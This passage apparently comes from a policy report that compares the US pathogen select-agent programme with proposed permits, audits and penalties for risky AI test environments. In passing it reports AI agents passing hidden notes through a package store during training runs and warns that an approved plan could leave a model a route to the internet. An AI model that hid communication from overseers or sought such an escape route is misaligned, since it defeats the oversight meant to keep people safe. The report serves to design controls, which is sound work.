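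Since 2002, federal law has required American laboratories to register before they possess or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the system, called the Federal Select Agent Program.

A laboratory must name a responsible official and submit plans for safety, security and emergencies. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors can examine the premises before registration and return without notice. Registration lasts up to three years and covers specified agents, places and work, so the laboratory needs an amendment before changing any of them. It must also inspect its own rooms and hold drills every year. A few especially risky experiments, including some that would make a pathogen resistant to drugs, need separate approval.

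#### The equivalents for AI tests

The facility would be a class of test environments together with its package stores, credentials and monitoring. A street address would do little to identify it, because one environment may use servers in several countries.

The permit would specify the models, the disabled safeguards, the network rules and the maximum number of simultaneous runs. The operator would need an amendment before changing any of these, which would address configuration drift. A test with a much more capable model could need separate approval, as the riskiest pathogen experiments do. The responsible official would have authority to stop a run at any hour.

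The inspector could be a civil servant, as in the pathogen programme, or a private auditor licensed and assigned by the regulator. Civil servants don't need repeat business from the laboratory. Private auditors would be quicker to find, because few officials have built or attacked an AI sandbox.

The greatest difference between pathogen laboratories and AI test environments is how quickly they can be set up and changed. A pathogen laboratory takes years to build, so its owner can wait for a certificate, but engineers can copy a test environment in minutes, and a new model can make last month's approval obsolete. A permit that took months would encourage AI laboratories to test less. The regulator would therefore have to approve each class of environment once and use an automatic check to clear each run.

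Pathogen inspectors begin with a list of known dangers, but an AI tester may not know how dangerous a model is until the test is over. The duty to get a permit should therefore depend on the test conditions, such as a large model running commands with its misuse filters off.

#### Failures under the pathogen rules

In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a bacterium on the list. The university was required to report the infection to the CDC but didn't until 2007, after a watchdog group had requested its records. The CDC then suspended the university's work with listed agents, and in 2008 the university agreed to pay $1 million.

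For about a decade, a registered military laboratory at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah sent out anthrax samples that it believed it had killed with radiation. In 2015, a commercial laboratory discovered that some were still alive. Dugway had inspectors and a procedure, but the procedure didn't reliably kill the spores. An AI permit could fail in the same way if everyone followed an approved plan that left the model a route to the internet.

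### Enforcing an audit requirement

#### Finding a run that nobody reported

To anyone outside the company, an unaudited run looks much like ordinary computing. The regulator could wait for a victim or a whistleblower to come forward, as in the Texas A&M case, but by then the model might already have done harm.

A law could require developers to log every time someone starts a model with its misuse filters off. Inspectors could then check a sample of the log against cloud bills, staff messages and the records of the system that serves the model. Having evaluators inside the laboratory would make this easier. These measures would not reliably expose a company that kept a second, secret system, though the company would find it difficult to hide one from its own engineers.

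Companies could also avoid the rule by calling a test something else. At OpenAI, agents began passing notes through the package store mostly during training runs, which a law limited to "evaluations" might not cover. A safer rule would base the audit requirement on what the model can do in the environment rather than on why the company is running it.

#### Contractors and servers abroad

American and British inspectors have no automatic right to enter a data centre in another country. The law should therefore make the developer responsible for the audit, wherever the run takes place, and require its contracts with hosts to give inspectors access. If a foreign host refused, the developer would have to use another one.

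US drug law offers a precedent. The Food and Drug Administration can't make a foreign factory admit its inspectors, but it can block imports of drugs from a factory that refuses. A regulator could similarly block the release of a model tested in an environment that its inspectors couldn't enter. This wouldn't affect a foreign developer that never sold the model in the regulator's country, even if the model attacked companies there. Dealing with that developer would require cooperation from its own government, which is the best argument for something like the Manchester Compact.

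#### Urgent tests

Waiting for an audit would sometimes be dangerous, for example if officials needed to know quickly whether a stolen model could attack hospitals. The pathogen rules let the government grant a 30-day exemption in a public health emergency and extend it once. An AI law could do the same if the test had no internet access, someone watched it throughout and an auditor examined it afterwards. An upcoming commercial release should not count as an emergency, because most tests would then qualify.

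#### Governments' own testers

AISI's incident shows that public bodies need auditing too. The SAFE AI Act would give government evaluators more models to test, so they could end up carrying out more risky runs. An agency is unlikely to fine itself, and some of its tests may be secret.

The pathogen programme faces the same conflict of interest because the CDC both runs and regulates laboratories. The Department of Agriculture therefore leads inspections of the CDC's laboratories. Even so, the US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw. For AI, security-cleared auditors from another agency could inspect secret tests and report to a legislative committee. AISI and CAISI could also inspect each other, if their governments trusted one another enough.

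#### Penalties

A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If *G* is the gain and *p* is the chance of detection, the fine *F* has to satisfy:

F > G ÷ p

If skipping an audit saves a laboratory $1 million in costs and delay, and the regulator detects one case in 20, the fine would have to be more than $20 million to make skipping unprofitable. The earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act set a penalty of $1 million per violation. Even if the regulator detected every case, a single penalty of that size would only cancel out the saving.

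If every run counted as a separate violation, the 400 Tellmarsh runs would cost $400 million. A 2025 Senate bill would instead fine developers at least $1 million a day for deploying an advanced system without taking part in federal testing, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The Tellmarsh runs would take 25 days, so the fine would be at least $25 million, which is just enough in this example.

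Fines that large would bankrupt a small testing firm but might not trouble the richest laboratories. Suspending permission to test would probably affect both. A laboratory that needed approved test results to release its next model would lose time to its competitors during the suspension, and it couldn't pay to get that time back.
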